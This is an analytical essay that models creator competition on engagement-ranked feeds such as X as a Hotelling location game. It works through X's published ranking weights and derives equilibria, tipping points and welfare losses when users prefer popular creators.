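# Engagement-driven ranking as a Hotelling location game: multiple equilibria and welfare loss on content platforms

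## Creators, ranked feeds and the Hotelling-Downs line

Engagement-driven ranking orders posts, videos or articles by users' past or predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Most recommender systems, the software that picks what each user of a platform sees, prioritise engagement over everything else. Creators, the people and organisations that publish content, want as large an audience as they can get, so these rankings matter a great deal to them. A creator can see which posts did well last month and make more of the same. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe creators shifting toward formats and topics with a record of high engagement, such as emotional or sensational ones.

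In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling modelled where two shops would open along a road if each wanted as many customers as possible. He noted that the road could also represent things other than distance, such as the programmes that political candidates offer to voters. In 1957 Anthony Downs built a theory of party competition on the same line, so the model is often named after both men. It predicts where competitors settle and how far customers travel as a result. Later versions add a taste for whatever is already popular, which can give the same game several stable outcomes. These results carry over to what creators make and how well it suits their audience if creators on a ranked feed are in the position of Hotelling's shops, which depends partly on how the feed chooses what to show.

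### How a feed scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, is a good worked example because it has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023. The August 2026 release included the ranking weights. In remarks to TechCrunch that Slashdot reproduced, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves.

When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of a few dozen actions: like the post, reply, copy the link, follow the author, mute the author, report the post. Every action has a weight, positive or negative, and the post's score is a weighted sum:

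S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, take this formula from the 2023 code and report that the 2026 code still uses it, but with different weights. In May 2026, X also described the final score as a weighted combination of predictions.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code whose writer read it with AI help, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Another post has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks higher. If the second post also has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being reported, its score falls by 0.117 to 0.053, and it ranks below the first. The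 penalty has to be large because reports are rare. At these weights, ten percentage points of predicted likes add as much to the score as one point of predicted replies, so a creator can raise a post's rank through either. Li and Gao treat this substitution as the central feature of the design.

Ranking weights change, so any particular weight needs a date. A reply counted for 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 by December. Nobody outside the company could do this arithmetic for the 2025 release. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 30 ranking weights in that release, all set to zero by default, with their real values kept outside the code. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the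 code it publishes.

According to the blog walk-through, the August code adjusts scores after computing the weighted sum. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third keeps 43.75%. A further step penalises candidate posts that resemble one another too closely, which matters for any theory in which rival creators end up making the same thing.

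So far, the formula doesn't include the likes a post already has, but popularity still reinforces itself indirectly. Users react to what the system shows them, and the model learns its next predictions from those reactions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how creators whose content gets early engagement then receive more promotion, which brings more engagement. This loop is called popularity feedback.

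Raw engagement counts also seem to affect what X recommends. X's description lists them among the information that the system attaches to candidate posts. According to Mick's reading of the December code, a post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it, and early likes help decide which new post from an account with under 50,000 followers gets a trial in strangers' feeds. That trial rewards a quick start, but it also gives small accounts a place that ordinary ranking might never have given them. The published weights alone are therefore not enough to determine how strong popularity feedback is on X.

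### Two creators on a line

The classic game leaves out popularity. *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues, 2018) restates it with two bloggers in place of two shops. Each blogger chooses a mix of news and articles, represented as a point between 0 and 1. Users' preferred mixes are spread evenly over the same interval. The recommender sends each user to the nearest blog, and blogs that are equally near split the users between them. Each blogger wants only to maximize their share of users and can change position without penalty. Every user reads a blog, so the shares always add up to 1.

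The two creators are at positions a and b, with a to the left of b. The user at the midpoint, (a + b)/2, is indifferent between them. Everyone to the left of that point goes to the left-hand creator, whose share is therefore (a + b)/2. If this creator moves right by a small distance d, the share grows by d/2, because the boundary shifts toward the rival and the users on the far left still have no nearer option. The right-hand creator gains by moving left for the same reason.

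Two creators at 1/4 and 3/4 each have half of the users. If the left-hand creator moves to 0.70, the boundary between their audiences moves to 0.725, giving that creator 72.5% of the users. From any two separate positions, either creator can gain by moving closer to the other, so no such positions can last.

Suppose instead that both creators sit at the same point and each gets half of the users. If that point is 0.4, either creator can move slightly to the right and take nearly 60%. This gain disappears only at 1/2, where moving a distance d in either direction cuts the mover's share to 1/2 − d/2. Both creators therefore choose the centre and publish the same thing, a result economists call minimal differentiation.

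The pair of positions (1/2, 1/2) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. A Nash equilibrium in which the choices are positions can be called a "positioning equilibrium". This one is also "pure", because each creator picks one position rather than choosing at random among several.

An equilibrium need not be good for the audience. A natural measure of the harm is the mismatch cost, the total distance between what users want and what they consume. With both creators at the centre, users lie at distances from 0 to 1/2 on either side. Each side contributes the area of a triangle with base and height 1/2, which is 1/8, so the total is 1/4. With creators at 1/4 and 3/4, no user is further than 1/4 from the nearest creator. The line divides into four stretches of length 1/4, and each contributes a triangle of area 1/32, so the total is 1/8, the lowest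 that two creators can achieve. Since the users add up to 1, these totals are also average distances. Competition for audience therefore doubles the average distance between users and the content they consume, compared with the best pair of positions.

When both creators move from 1/4 and 3/4 to the centre, each still has half the audience. Fournier and Scarsini (2014), in *Hotelling Games on Networks*, measure efficiency from the customers' side because the sellers always divide a fixed total. They use two ratios, the price of anarchy and the price of stability. The price of anarchy is the mismatch cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost any set of positions could achieve. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Two creators have only one equilibrium, so both ratios equal (1/4)/(1/8) = 2.

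### More than two creators

When a third creator joins, meeting at the centre is no longer an equilibrium, and no other pure equilibrium exists. If all three share a point, each has a third of the users, and any one of them can take about half or more by moving slightly toward the longer side of the line. If they don't all share a point, at least one of the outermost creators is alone and gains by moving inward. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that an equilibrium does exist when creators can choose their positions at random.

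The same reasoning applies with more creators. An outermost creator who stands alone always gains by moving inward, so in equilibrium at least two creators must share each outermost position. Four creators form pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, and each gets a quarter of the audience. A creator who left a pair for the gap in the middle would still get a quarter, so no one gains by moving there. Five creators form pairs at 1/6 and 5/6, with one creator at the centre who gets a third of the audience while the others get a sixth each. Apart from swapping who stands where, these are the only equilibria for four and five creators.

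With six or more creators, there are infinitely many equilibria. With exactly six, the equilibria have pairs of creators at x and 1 − x and single creators at 3x and 1 − 3x, for any x from 1/8 to 1/6. At x = 1/6, the two inner creators meet at the centre, which leaves three pairs and a mismatch cost of 1/12. At x = 1/8, the inner creators are at 3/8 and 5/8, and the cost falls to 1/16. No creator can gain by moving alone from either arrangement, but the audience's mismatch cost is a third higher at x = 1/6 than at x = 1/8.

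With n creators, the lowest possible average distance from a user to the nearest creator is 1/(4n), which requires the creators to stand at the midpoints of n equal segments. Fournier and Scarsini calculate the ratio of the average distance in equilibrium to this minimum. For the worst equilibrium, this ratio (the price of anarchy) is 2 when n is even and 2n/(n + 1) when n is odd and greater than 3. For the best equilibrium, it (the price of stability) is n/(n − 2) when n is at least 4.

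| Creators | Lowest possible cost | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | no pure equilibrium | no pure equilibrium | – | – |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 1/12 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/40 | 1/32 | 1/20 | 1.25 | 2 |

As the number of creators grows, the best equilibrium approaches the optimum, while the worst stays at about twice the optimal cost. Fournier and Scarsini prove that the same two limits hold when users are located on any network of finite length, so the factor of two is not specific to the line. They conclude that, with many sellers, a planner can get close to the optimum by proposing a good equilibrium, which the sellers then have no reason to leave.

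For platforms, though, the ratio can mislead. With a thousand creators, the worst equilibrium leaves the average user 1/2,000 from the nearest content, when 1/4,000 is possible. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, even though it is still a factor of two. A platform with many creators competing on a single line would therefore serve its users rather well, provided they always got the nearest item. If ranked feeds do real damage through creators' choice of position, the cause must be something missing from the classic game, and popularity feedback is an obvious candidate.

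### From the line to the platform

Ben-Porat and colleagues think location games fit recommender systems very well, because many of these systems place users and content in a common space and match users with nearby content. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a standard way to build such a space. The method gives each user and each item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

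Unlike a line, this space has many dimensions, and the score is not strictly a distance. Doubling all the numbers in an item's list doubles its score with every user who already scores it positively, even though its direction stays the same. Tastes may also be spread unevenly, and Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that location games may then have no pure equilibrium. X's weighted sum differs further from the line because it ranks posts by predicted actions, and a user may well reply to a post far from anything they wanted to read.

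The correspondence is best treated as a set of separate hypotheses, any of which could fail while the others hold.

| In the location game | On a platform | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Seller or candidate | Creator | Creators want audience above all and can change what they make |
| Location on the line | Position of content in topic, style or politics | A few dimensions capture most of what users care about |
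| Evenly spread customers | Users and their tastes | Clusters of taste do not overturn the results |
| Each customer goes to the nearest seller | The feed shows each user the highest-scoring posts | Predicted engagement falls with distance from the user's taste |
| Share of customers | Share of views or watch time | Creators divide a roughly fixed total of attention |
| Distance travelled | Mismatch cost | Distance measures what users lose |
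| Preference for the busier seller (later versions) | Popularity feedback | An audience already won raises a creator's chances with the next user |

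## How a preference for popular options creates several equilibria

In the classic game users care only about distance, so a creator gains nothing from already being popular. Fournier and Schröder (2024), in *Popularity in location games*, bring popularity in with a single term. A user whose taste lies at v gets this utility from creator i:

u = θ + a·sᵢ − |v − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the creator's position, sᵢ is the creator's share of the audience, and θ is the value of having something to read or watch. Fournier and Schröder keep θ at 1 or above so that every user picks one of the two creators. Earlier, a stood for a position, but from here on it is the popularity weight, a number between 0 and 1 that converts audience share into distance. When a is 0.2, a user likes a creator whom everyone follows as much as a creator whom nobody follows but who is a fifth of the line closer.

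Fournier and Schröder give several reasons for the extra term. Some people take popularity as a sign of quality when they can't judge for themselves, and some like to conform. In elections, popular candidates also get more media coverage. This last reason is the closest to how a ranked feed works, because a popular creator gets more exposure whether or not users care about popularity itself. The model also has no prices, and Fournier and Schröder suggest it for media funded by advertising, so it fits creators with little adjustment.

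With the new term, users' choices depend on the creators' audience shares, which in turn depend on those choices. An audience equilibrium (Fournier and Schröder call it a market equilibrium) is a division of the audience in which no user wants to switch creators, given the creators' positions. Some pairs of positions have one such equilibrium, while others have three or five.

### How the audience can divide

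Let the creators be at x₁ and x₂, with x₁ on the left, and let s be the left-hand creator's share. Popularity gives the left-hand creator an advantage of a·s − a(1 − s) = a(2s − 1), which is a times their lead in share. The lead is at most 1, so the advantage is at most a.

Distance can offset or reinforce the effect of popularity, depending on the user's location. Users to the left of x₁ are closer to the left-hand creator by the whole gap, x₂ − x₁, and users to the right of x₂ are closer to the right-hand creator by the same amount. Between x₁ and x₂, the distance advantage shifts steadily from the left-hand creator to the right-hand one.

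When the gap is wider than a, popularity can never outweigh it. Users on the far left stay with the left-hand creator whatever the shares are, users on the far right stay with the right-hand creator, and the boundary has to fall somewhere in between. At the boundary the two advantages cancel:

x₁ + x₂ − 2s + a(2s − 1) = 0, so s = (x₁ + x₂ − a) / (2(1 − a))

There is only one solution, so there is only one audience equilibrium. When a = 0, the solution is the midpoint between the two creators, as in the classic game. A preference for popular options widens any lead a creator gets from position. Creators at 0.3 and 0.8 get 55% and 45% of the audience when a = 0, and 56.25% and 43.75% when a = 0.2.

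When the gap is a or less, one creator can hold the entire audience. If the left-hand creator has everyone, their popularity advantage is a, which is at least as large as the gap, so even users at the far right have no reason to leave. The same holds for the right-hand creator, so s = 0 and s = 1 are both audience equilibria.

Another, less obvious kind of equilibrium arises when the left-hand creator's lead is just large enough for a(2s − 1) to equal the gap. Every user to the right of x₂ is then indifferent, and these users can divide between the creators in any proportion. The division is an equilibrium only if it produces the lead that makes them indifferent, which requires s = 1/2 + (x₂ − x₁)/(2a). This share must exceed x₂, since the users to the left of x₂ all go to the left-hand creator. In the mirror image, the users to the left of x₁ are indifferent and s = 1/2 − (x₂ − x₁)/(2a),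 which must be less than x₁. At least one of these two equilibria always exists. When both do, the equilibrium with a boundary between the creators exists as well, for a total of five audience equilibria; otherwise there are three.

Fournier and Schröder's own example has a = 1/2 and creators at 1/3 and 2/3, a gap of 1/3.

| Left-hand creator's share | Larger creator's popularity advantage | Indifferent users |
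|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | none |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | everyone left of 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | only the user at 1/2 |
| 5/6 | 1/3 | everyone right of 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | none |

The share of 1/6 is surprising but correct, because a user at 1/6 does equally well with either creator. The user gets θ + 1/12 − 1/6 from the left-hand creator and θ + 5/12 − 1/2 from the right-hand one, and both equal θ − 1/12.

If both creators are on the same side of the centre, there may be only three equilibria. With a still at 1/2 and creators at 0.1 and 0.4, the left-hand creator's share can be 0, 0.8 or 1.

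### Which divisions last

Fournier and Schröder count all of these as audience equilibria, but some would not last if a few users changed their choice. The check below, which is not in their paper, starts from any split of the audience, lets every user choose again given that split, and repeats. Tolotti and Yepez (2018) use the same procedure in *Hotelling-Bertrand duopoly competition under firm-specific network effects* to discard unstable splits in a related model with prices.

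In the same example, suppose chance gives the left-hand creator 60% of the audience. The 20-point lead offsets 0.1 of distance, which moves the boundary from 0.5 to 0.55. The creator's share therefore falls to 55%, then to 52.5% in the next round. Each round multiplies the lead by a, here one half, so the lead shrinks toward zero. A starting share of 80% also falls toward 50%, passing through 65% and 57.5%.

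At 84%, however, the left-hand creator's lead of 68 points is worth 0.34, slightly more than the 0.333 gap between the creators. Even users at the far right now prefer the left-hand creator, so the whole audience switches to that creator in one round. The threshold is a share of 5/6. Just above it, everyone goes to the left-hand creator, and just below it, the audience drifts back to an even split. The share of 1/6 is the equivalent threshold for the right-hand creator. Of the five audience equilibria, an audience could therefore settle at 0, 1/2 or 1, while 1/6 and 5/6 are only tipping points.

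In general, a lead tips the audience at once when the lead multiplied by *a* is greater than the gap between the creators' positions. A smaller lead is therefore enough when the creators are closer together. The example requires a lead of 67 points, but 10 points would be enough if the same two creators were 0.05 apart.

When two creators take identical positions, any lead is enough for one of them to win the whole audience. A creator with 50.1% of the audience offers the same thing as the rival and is slightly more popular, so nobody has a reason to stay with the rival. Two creators at the centre can still split their users evenly, as in the classic result, but the split is unstable because any small disturbance will move all the users to one creator.

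Tipping does not always require an early lead. If the creators at 0.1 and 0.4 start with equal audiences, the left-hand creator's share falls to 25%, then 12.5%, then zero. That creator would have needed more than 80% of the audience at the start to avoid this, because the rival is much closer to most users.

These results do not require all users to choose at the same moment. If only a tenth of them reconsider in each round, the shares move in the same directions, but more slowly, and tip at the same points.

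### What creators expect after a move

When there are several audience equilibria, a creator who considers moving can work out which divisions of the audience might follow, but not which one will. Fournier and Schröder therefore give creators a belief about it. A positioning equilibrium is then a pair of positions and an actual division of the audience such that neither creator expects a larger share from moving. They analyze three cases, in which creators expect the best audience equilibrium, average over all of them, or expect the worst.

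If creators are optimists, there is no positioning equilibrium at any value of a. A creator who moves to within a of the rival could win the entire audience, and an optimist expects to. Because the two creators' shares add up to 1, at least one of them has less than the entire audience and expects to gain from such a move.

Neutral creators treat every possible audience equilibrium as equally likely. If the rival is at x₂, a creator can always move to the mirror position, 1 − x₂. The positions are then symmetric about the centre, so for every audience equilibrium that gives the creator a share s, another gives 1 − s, and the average is 1/2. A creator already at 1 − x₂ can get arbitrarily close to that average by moving a tiny distance. Neither creator will therefore accept less than half, so each must have exactly half.

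If the rival is off-centre, say to the right, the creator can do better than the mirror position by locating slightly closer to the centre. If the gap between them is more than a, the only possible share is (x₁ + x₂ − a)/(2(1 − a)), which equals 1/2 at the mirror position and rises with x₁, so the move takes it above 1/2. If the gap is a or less, there are five possible shares. Two are 0 and 1, and two are the tipping points, which also add up to 1. The fifth is given by the same formula and is above 1/2, so the average of the five is too. One creator can therefore gain by moving whenever either is off-centre, which leaves both at the centre as the only possible equilibrium.

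Whether it is an equilibrium for both creators to stay at the centre depends on a. Suppose one creator moves a distance d away. When a is at most 1/2, there is still an audience equilibrium with a boundary between the creators, which gives the mover a share of 1/2 − d/(2(1 − a)). Any other possible shares cancel in pairs as before, so the mover's average share falls below 1/2 and the creator does better to stay. When a is above 1/2, neither that boundary nor the lower tipping point exists. Any move from the centre then has d at most a, so the mover's possible shares are 0, 1/2 + d/(2a) and 1. Their average is 1/2 + d/(6a), which is above 1/2, so the creator gains by leaving and no positioning equilibrium remains.

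Neutral creators meet at the centre when a ≤ 1/2, as in the classic game, and have no equilibrium when a > 1/2. Fournier and Schröder interpret the result for a ≤ 1/2 as evidence that minimal differentiation persists under a moderate preference for popular options.

The second half is hard to accept. Suppose a is 0.6 and a creator moves from the centre to the end of the line. The creator's possible shares are 0, 11/12 and 1, and a neutral creator expects their average, 64%. But 11/12 is a tipping point. The creator would have to start with more than 11/12 of the audience to end up with all of it, and would lose everyone if they started with less. Averaging the three shares treats that threshold as a likely result.

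Tolotti and Yepez use a better weighting, in which firms ignore unstable splits and give each stable one a probability equal to the fraction of starting splits that lead to it. Under this weighting, moving to the end of the line gives an expected share of 8%. If Fournier and Schröder's creators judged every pair of positions this way, they would choose the centre for every a between 0 and 1. The mirror argument still rules out all other pairs, and moving a distance d from the centre lowers a creator's expected share by d/(2a) when a is above 1/2, and by a smaller positive amount when a is below 1/2. The non-existence result therefore comes from the equal weighting rather than from popularity. The creators would not share the centre for long, however, because one of them, with equal probability for each, would end up with the whole audience.

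### Why pessimists keep apart

A pessimist expects the worst audience equilibrium that could follow a move. If the move ends within a distance *a* of the rival, the pessimist's share in that equilibrium is zero. Only positions more than *a* away from the rival are safe, because there the audience can divide in just one way.

Suppose a is 0.2 and the creators are at 0.4 and 0.6, each with half the audience. In the classic game, the left-hand creator would move to 0.5 and take 55%. Here, the same move could give that creator 0, 1/4, 9/16, 3/4 or all of the audience, and a pessimistic creator assumes it will be 0. The only moves that avoid this risk are to the left of 0.4, which gives slightly less than half the audience, or to the right of 0.8, which gives less than a quarter. The creator therefore stays at 0.4, and by symmetry the rival stays at 0.6.

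The same reasoning gives Fournier and Schröder's two general limits. In equilibrium, creators' positions differ by at most *a*, because if they were farther apart, either creator could move a little closer, stay in the safe zone and gain.

A creator's best safe move is to locate slightly more than a distance a from the rival, on the side with more room. If the rival is at x, at or to the left of the centre, this yields a share of almost 1 − x/(1 − a). That share is smallest when the rival is at the centre, where it is (1 − 2a)/(2(1 − a)). In equilibrium, each creator gets at least this smallest share, so their shares differ by at most a/(1 − a). If a is 0.2, each gets at least 37.5% and the shares differ by at most 25 percentage points. Creators at 0.3 and 0.5 reach this maximum difference.

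Within these limits the equilibria form a continuum. Two creators placed symmetrically around the centre, with the audience split evenly, are in equilibrium if the left-hand creator is between (1 − a)/2 and 1/2. When a is 0.2, these symmetric equilibria range from creators at 0.4 and 0.6 to both at the centre. When a is 1/2, the widest pair is at 1/4 and 3/4, the positions that minimise mismatch cost for two creators. Asymmetric pairs can also be equilibria. For example, when a is 1/2, creators at 0.2 and 0.6 can stay there with 30% and 70% of the audience.

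Once a reaches 1/2, no position on the line is safe against a rival at the centre. A pessimistic creator with no audience then has nothing to gain from moving, so there can be an equilibrium in which one creator at the centre has the whole audience and another nearby has none.

Not all of these equilibria are robust. With a = 0.2, creators at 0.48 and 0.52 can hold 40% and 60% of the audience in equilibrium, by Fournier and Schröder's definition. But the larger creator's 20-point lead is exactly the tipping threshold for a gap of 0.04, so one more user would tip the audience. Pairs that split the audience evenly and have some distance between them are much more robust. At 0.4 and 0.6, tipping would require a lead equal to the whole audience.

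The belief is also asymmetric, because a pessimistic creator fears the worst after a move but assumes the present division of the audience will hold. Yet when two creators are within distance a of each other, either could lose its whole audience even if neither moves. If creators feared this too, there would be no positioning equilibrium for a below 1/2. Creators within that distance would value their positions at zero and move to safe ones, while creators further apart would move slightly closer together.

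### Which belief fits a ranked feed

Creators on a feed usually know even less than the creators in this game. They don't know a, and they often can't see the ranking weights, which X withheld in 2025. They may therefore have no reason to expect one lasting outcome over another, but that doesn't justify the neutral belief, which also counts outcomes that would not last.

The outcome depends on where the audience starts. Under the repeated choosing described above, a creator whom nobody follows at first ends up with the smallest equilibrium share of the audience, and one whom everyone follows at first ends up with the largest. The pessimistic forecast is therefore correct for a newcomer, and the optimistic one is correct for a creator who already has the whole audience and would keep all of it through a move.

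A newcomer facing an established rival at the centre must locate more than a distance *a* from it to get any audience. When *a* is 0.2, the best position is just beyond 0.7 (or just below 0.3), which attracts about 37.5% of the audience. When *a* is 1/2 or more, no position gives the newcomer an audience. *Location Decisions of Competing Networks* (2012) reports a similar pattern in a Hotelling model of two rival networks, where the first entrant takes the centre and the second locates elsewhere when the network effect is of intermediate strength.

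Even a small initial audience can change this. Suppose the newcomer stands at 0.66 instead, inside the danger zone. They stay at zero if they start with no audience, but climb to 40% if they start with any share above 10%. In this model, the trial that X seems to give some new posts from small accounts could lift a newcomer over that threshold. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody can work out *a* from the published weights.

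Two creators who already have similar audiences may be wrong to fear that moving closer would lose them everyone. In the earlier example, the pessimists are at 0.4 and 0.6, and a is 0.2. If the left-hand creator jumps to 0.57 and keeps their half of the audience during the move, the boundary shifts to 0.585. That gives them a 17-point lead, equivalent to 0.034 in distance. This exceeds the 0.03 gap between the two creators, so the rest of the audience switches to the left-hand creator.

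The distance between pessimistic creators therefore depends on the assumption that a creator who moves loses their audience. That is plausible when a creator changes subject completely and has to win users over from scratch, because the ranker's predictions for the account are based on reactions to the old material. It is much less plausible when someone with loyal followers makes a small shift in style. Creators can also try out a single post before committing themselves, which the game doesn't allow, and a failed post does far less damage than a failed channel. Pessimism probably describes newcomers and creators planning a drastic change better than it describes established creators making small adjustments. Small adjustments drive rivals together in the classic game, and users' preference for popular options does little to discourage them.

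### Crowding, clusters and prices

Popularity can also put people off. In 1983 Elon Kohlberg proposed a location game in which customers dislike queues, so a firm becomes less attractive as its market share grows. Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen (2015), in *Waiting in the queue on Hotelling's Main Street*, study a version in which each customer chooses the firm that minimizes distance plus *a* times the firm's share. This is Fournier and Schröder's formula with the sign of *a* reversed.

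This change removes the multiplicity. A firm that gains customers becomes less attractive, so any excess corrects itself, and Kohlberg showed that each set of locations leads to exactly one division of the market. Shares also change smoothly as firms move. In *Rationalizable Behavior in the Hotelling Model with Waiting Costs*, van Sloun (2025) explains that Kohlberg wanted this smoothness because in the original game a tiny move past a rival can make a firm's share jump.

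Peters and colleagues prove that two equal firms still meet at the centre for every a. With three firms there is still no pure equilibrium. With four or more, the classic results no longer hold if there is even slight crowding. In the classic four-firm equilibrium, a firm that leaves its pair for the middle keeps the same share, so any positive waiting cost makes the move profitable and breaks the equilibrium. A new equilibrium, with a pair at the centre and one firm alone on each side, appears only when a is at least 2(2 + √5), or about 8.5. With six firms the threshold is almost 30, and with five no positive a gives an equilibrium.

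It also matters whether the firms are equal. If one of two firms handles queues better, it often does best by locating next to its rival, while the slower firm always does best at some distance. One of them therefore always wants to move, and no pure equilibrium exists. Van Sloun shows that two locations remain if firms rule out only those that no reasonable guess about the rival could justify. When the waiting-cost weights are 1 and 3, these locations are 1/3 and 2/3.

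The positive sign seems right for most content, because a video doesn't take longer to play when more people watch it. Crowding might still matter where users want something from the creator personally, such as a reply.

Users can prefer a popular location instead of a popular seller. In *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy*, Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament (2026) divide a user's distance to a location by the number of sellers there, so two shops together attract a user as much as one shop half as far away. Their main example is shopping malls. On a platform, the counterpart would be a subject that users prefer because many creators cover it. Sellers at the same location split its customers equally, so none can tip the audience away from a neighbour, and a positioning equilibrium exists for any number of sellers. The tipping in Fournier and Schröder's game therefore requires users to tell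 creators apart and care which is bigger.

Grilo, Shy and Thisse (1997; published in a journal in 2001 as *Price competition when consumer behavior is characterized by conformity or vanity*) model two firms that set prices for consumers who like to buy what others buy. When this taste for conformity is not too strong, both firms stay in business but compete harder, and prices fall. When it is strong, there can be several equilibria, in which one firm has all the customers or the two split the market. Vanity, their term for a dislike of buying what others buy, weakens price competition.

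Tolotti and Yepez add the choice of location to this kind of model and let each firm have its own popularity weight. Firms choose locations, then prices, and then customers choose between them. The firms go to opposite ends of the line when popularity matters little and meet at the centre when it matters a lot. At the centre only one firm survives, and it could be either. For two equal firms, both patterns are equilibria over a range in between, and the firms are better off at the ends. The firm with the stronger brand usually has the better chance of surviving, but a stronger brand doesn't always help. In one of their examples, with the firms fixed at the ends of the line, a moderately stronger brand always takes the whole market, but a much stronger one gives its rival a chance again. That chance approaches one in three as the brand's strength grows without limit.

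Firms in that model stay far apart when the preference for popular options is weak, because distance reduces price competition. Creators funded by advertising don't charge users, so they lack this reason to stay away from the centre.

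## How much the audience loses in the popularity model

In the classic game with two creators, competition doubles the mismatch cost. Fournier and Schröder work out a similar ratio for their popularity model, but they measure welfare as the sum of all users' utilities, including what users gain from popularity. If the left-hand creator has a share s, then s users get a·s each from popularity and the other 1 − s users get a(1 − s) each, so

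W = θ + a(s² + (1 − s)²) − mismatch cost

The popularity term is lowest, at a/2, when the audience splits evenly. It is highest, at *a*, when everyone follows the same creator.

### The best arrangement for users

Suppose a planner could choose the creators' positions and the division of the audience. Each creator should stand in the middle of their own audience. Users spread over a stretch of length s are on average s/4 from its midpoint, so they contribute s²/4 to the mismatch cost, and the other creator's users contribute (1 − s)²/4. Welfare becomes

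W = θ + (a − 1/4)(s² + (1 − s)²)

If *a* is below 1/4, the planner minimises s² + (1 − s)² by splitting the audience evenly between creators at 1/4 and 3/4, which gives a welfare of θ − 1/8 + a/2. If *a* is above 1/4, the planner wants everyone to follow a single creator at the centre, which gives θ − 1/4 + a. At 1/4, every division is equally good. Fournier and Schröder find the same threshold by solving two optimisation problems.

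Above the threshold, the second creator contributes nothing to welfare. The second creator's position matters only because nearby users would switch if that creator were more than *a* from the centre.

The arrangement with the highest total welfare can be worse for most users. When *a* is 0.3, a user at 0.1 gets θ from the creator at 1/4 under an even split, but only θ − 0.1 if everyone follows a creator at the centre. Only users between 0.3 and 0.7, who make up 40% of the audience, are better off with the single creator, but their gains outweigh the losses of the other 60%.

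Adding utilities also assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to every user. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, object that game theory usually gives no grounds for such comparisons. In their two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the usual price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8. They propose multiplying the players' gains over a baseline instead of adding them, because the scaling factor then cancels out of the ratio.

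This would change little in the popularity model. With θ = 1 and zero utility as the baseline, a single central creator becomes better than the pair at 1/4 and 3/4 when *a* is about 0.27, compared with 0.25 under addition. A planner who cares only about the worst-off user would keep two creators until *a* reached 1/2.

### When both creators choose the centre

Neutral creators, who treat every audience equilibrium as equally likely, both settle at the centre when *a* is at most 1/2. Each has half of the audience, so welfare is θ − 1/4 + a/2. Since users want more utility but less distance, Fournier and Schröder invert the ratio used for distance, dividing the best possible welfare by welfare in equilibrium. A value of 1 still means no loss. There is only one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability.

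With θ = 1, the ratio is (7/8)/(3/4) = 7/6 when *a* is close to 0. It falls to 1/(7/8) = 8/7 at *a* = 1/4, then rises to (5/4)/1 = 5/4 at *a* = 1/2.

Up to a = 1/4, popularity adds a/2 to welfare both at the optimum and in equilibrium, so users' loss, the gap between the two, stays at 1/8. The ratio initially falls only because that loss is a smaller part of a larger total.

When a is above 1/4, the gap is a/2, which reaches 1/4 at a = 1/2. The planner would now choose a single central position, so users no longer lose because both creators publish the same thing, as they do when a is below 1/4. They lose because they are split between two identical creators and would be better off in one audience.

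This second kind of loss would soon disappear, since an even split between identical creators is unstable. Once a small disturbance tips the audience, everyone follows one central creator and welfare is θ − 1/4 + *a*, which is the optimum when *a* is at least 1/4. Tipping also helps when *a* is below 1/4. With *a* = 0.1 and θ = 1, it lowers the ratio from 1.16 to 1.09. The creator who lost everyone would then have a reason to move, so the tipped audience is not an equilibrium in Fournier and Schröder's sense. Still, by their measure of welfare, tipping at the centre is good for the audience as a whole, and the ratio rises as *a* increases above 1/4 only if the audience doesn't tip.

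### Pessimistic creators

When creators are pessimistic, meaning that they expect the worst audience equilibrium after any move, there are many positioning equilibria, and welfare differs between the best and the worst. In the worst, both creators locate at (1 − a)/2, or both at the mirror point (1 + a)/2, and each gets half the audience. Welfare is then θ − (1 − a)²/4.

Fournier and Schröder find this equilibrium by going through 15 cases, but there is a shorter proof. Anyone who follows the less popular creator must be at least as close to that creator as to the other, so the mismatch cost is never higher than it would be if everyone followed the more popular one. The more popular creator can't be further than a/2 from the centre, because otherwise the rival could take more than half of the audience from a safe position on the side with more room. If everyone follows a creator who is a/2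 from the centre, the mismatch cost is (1 + a²)/4, so no equilibrium has a higher mismatch cost than that. The popularity term can't be lower than a/2. The pair at (1 − a)/2 reaches both limits.

For small *a*, the best equilibrium is the widest symmetric pair, at (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2. From about *a* = 0.29, an uneven pair is better, with one creator at the centre and the other a distance *a* away. When *a* is 0.4, for example, the creators are at 0.1 and 0.5 and have 1/6 and 5/6 of the audience. Once *a* reaches 1/2, one central creator can have the whole audience in equilibrium. The planner would choose the same outcome, so the price of stability is 1.

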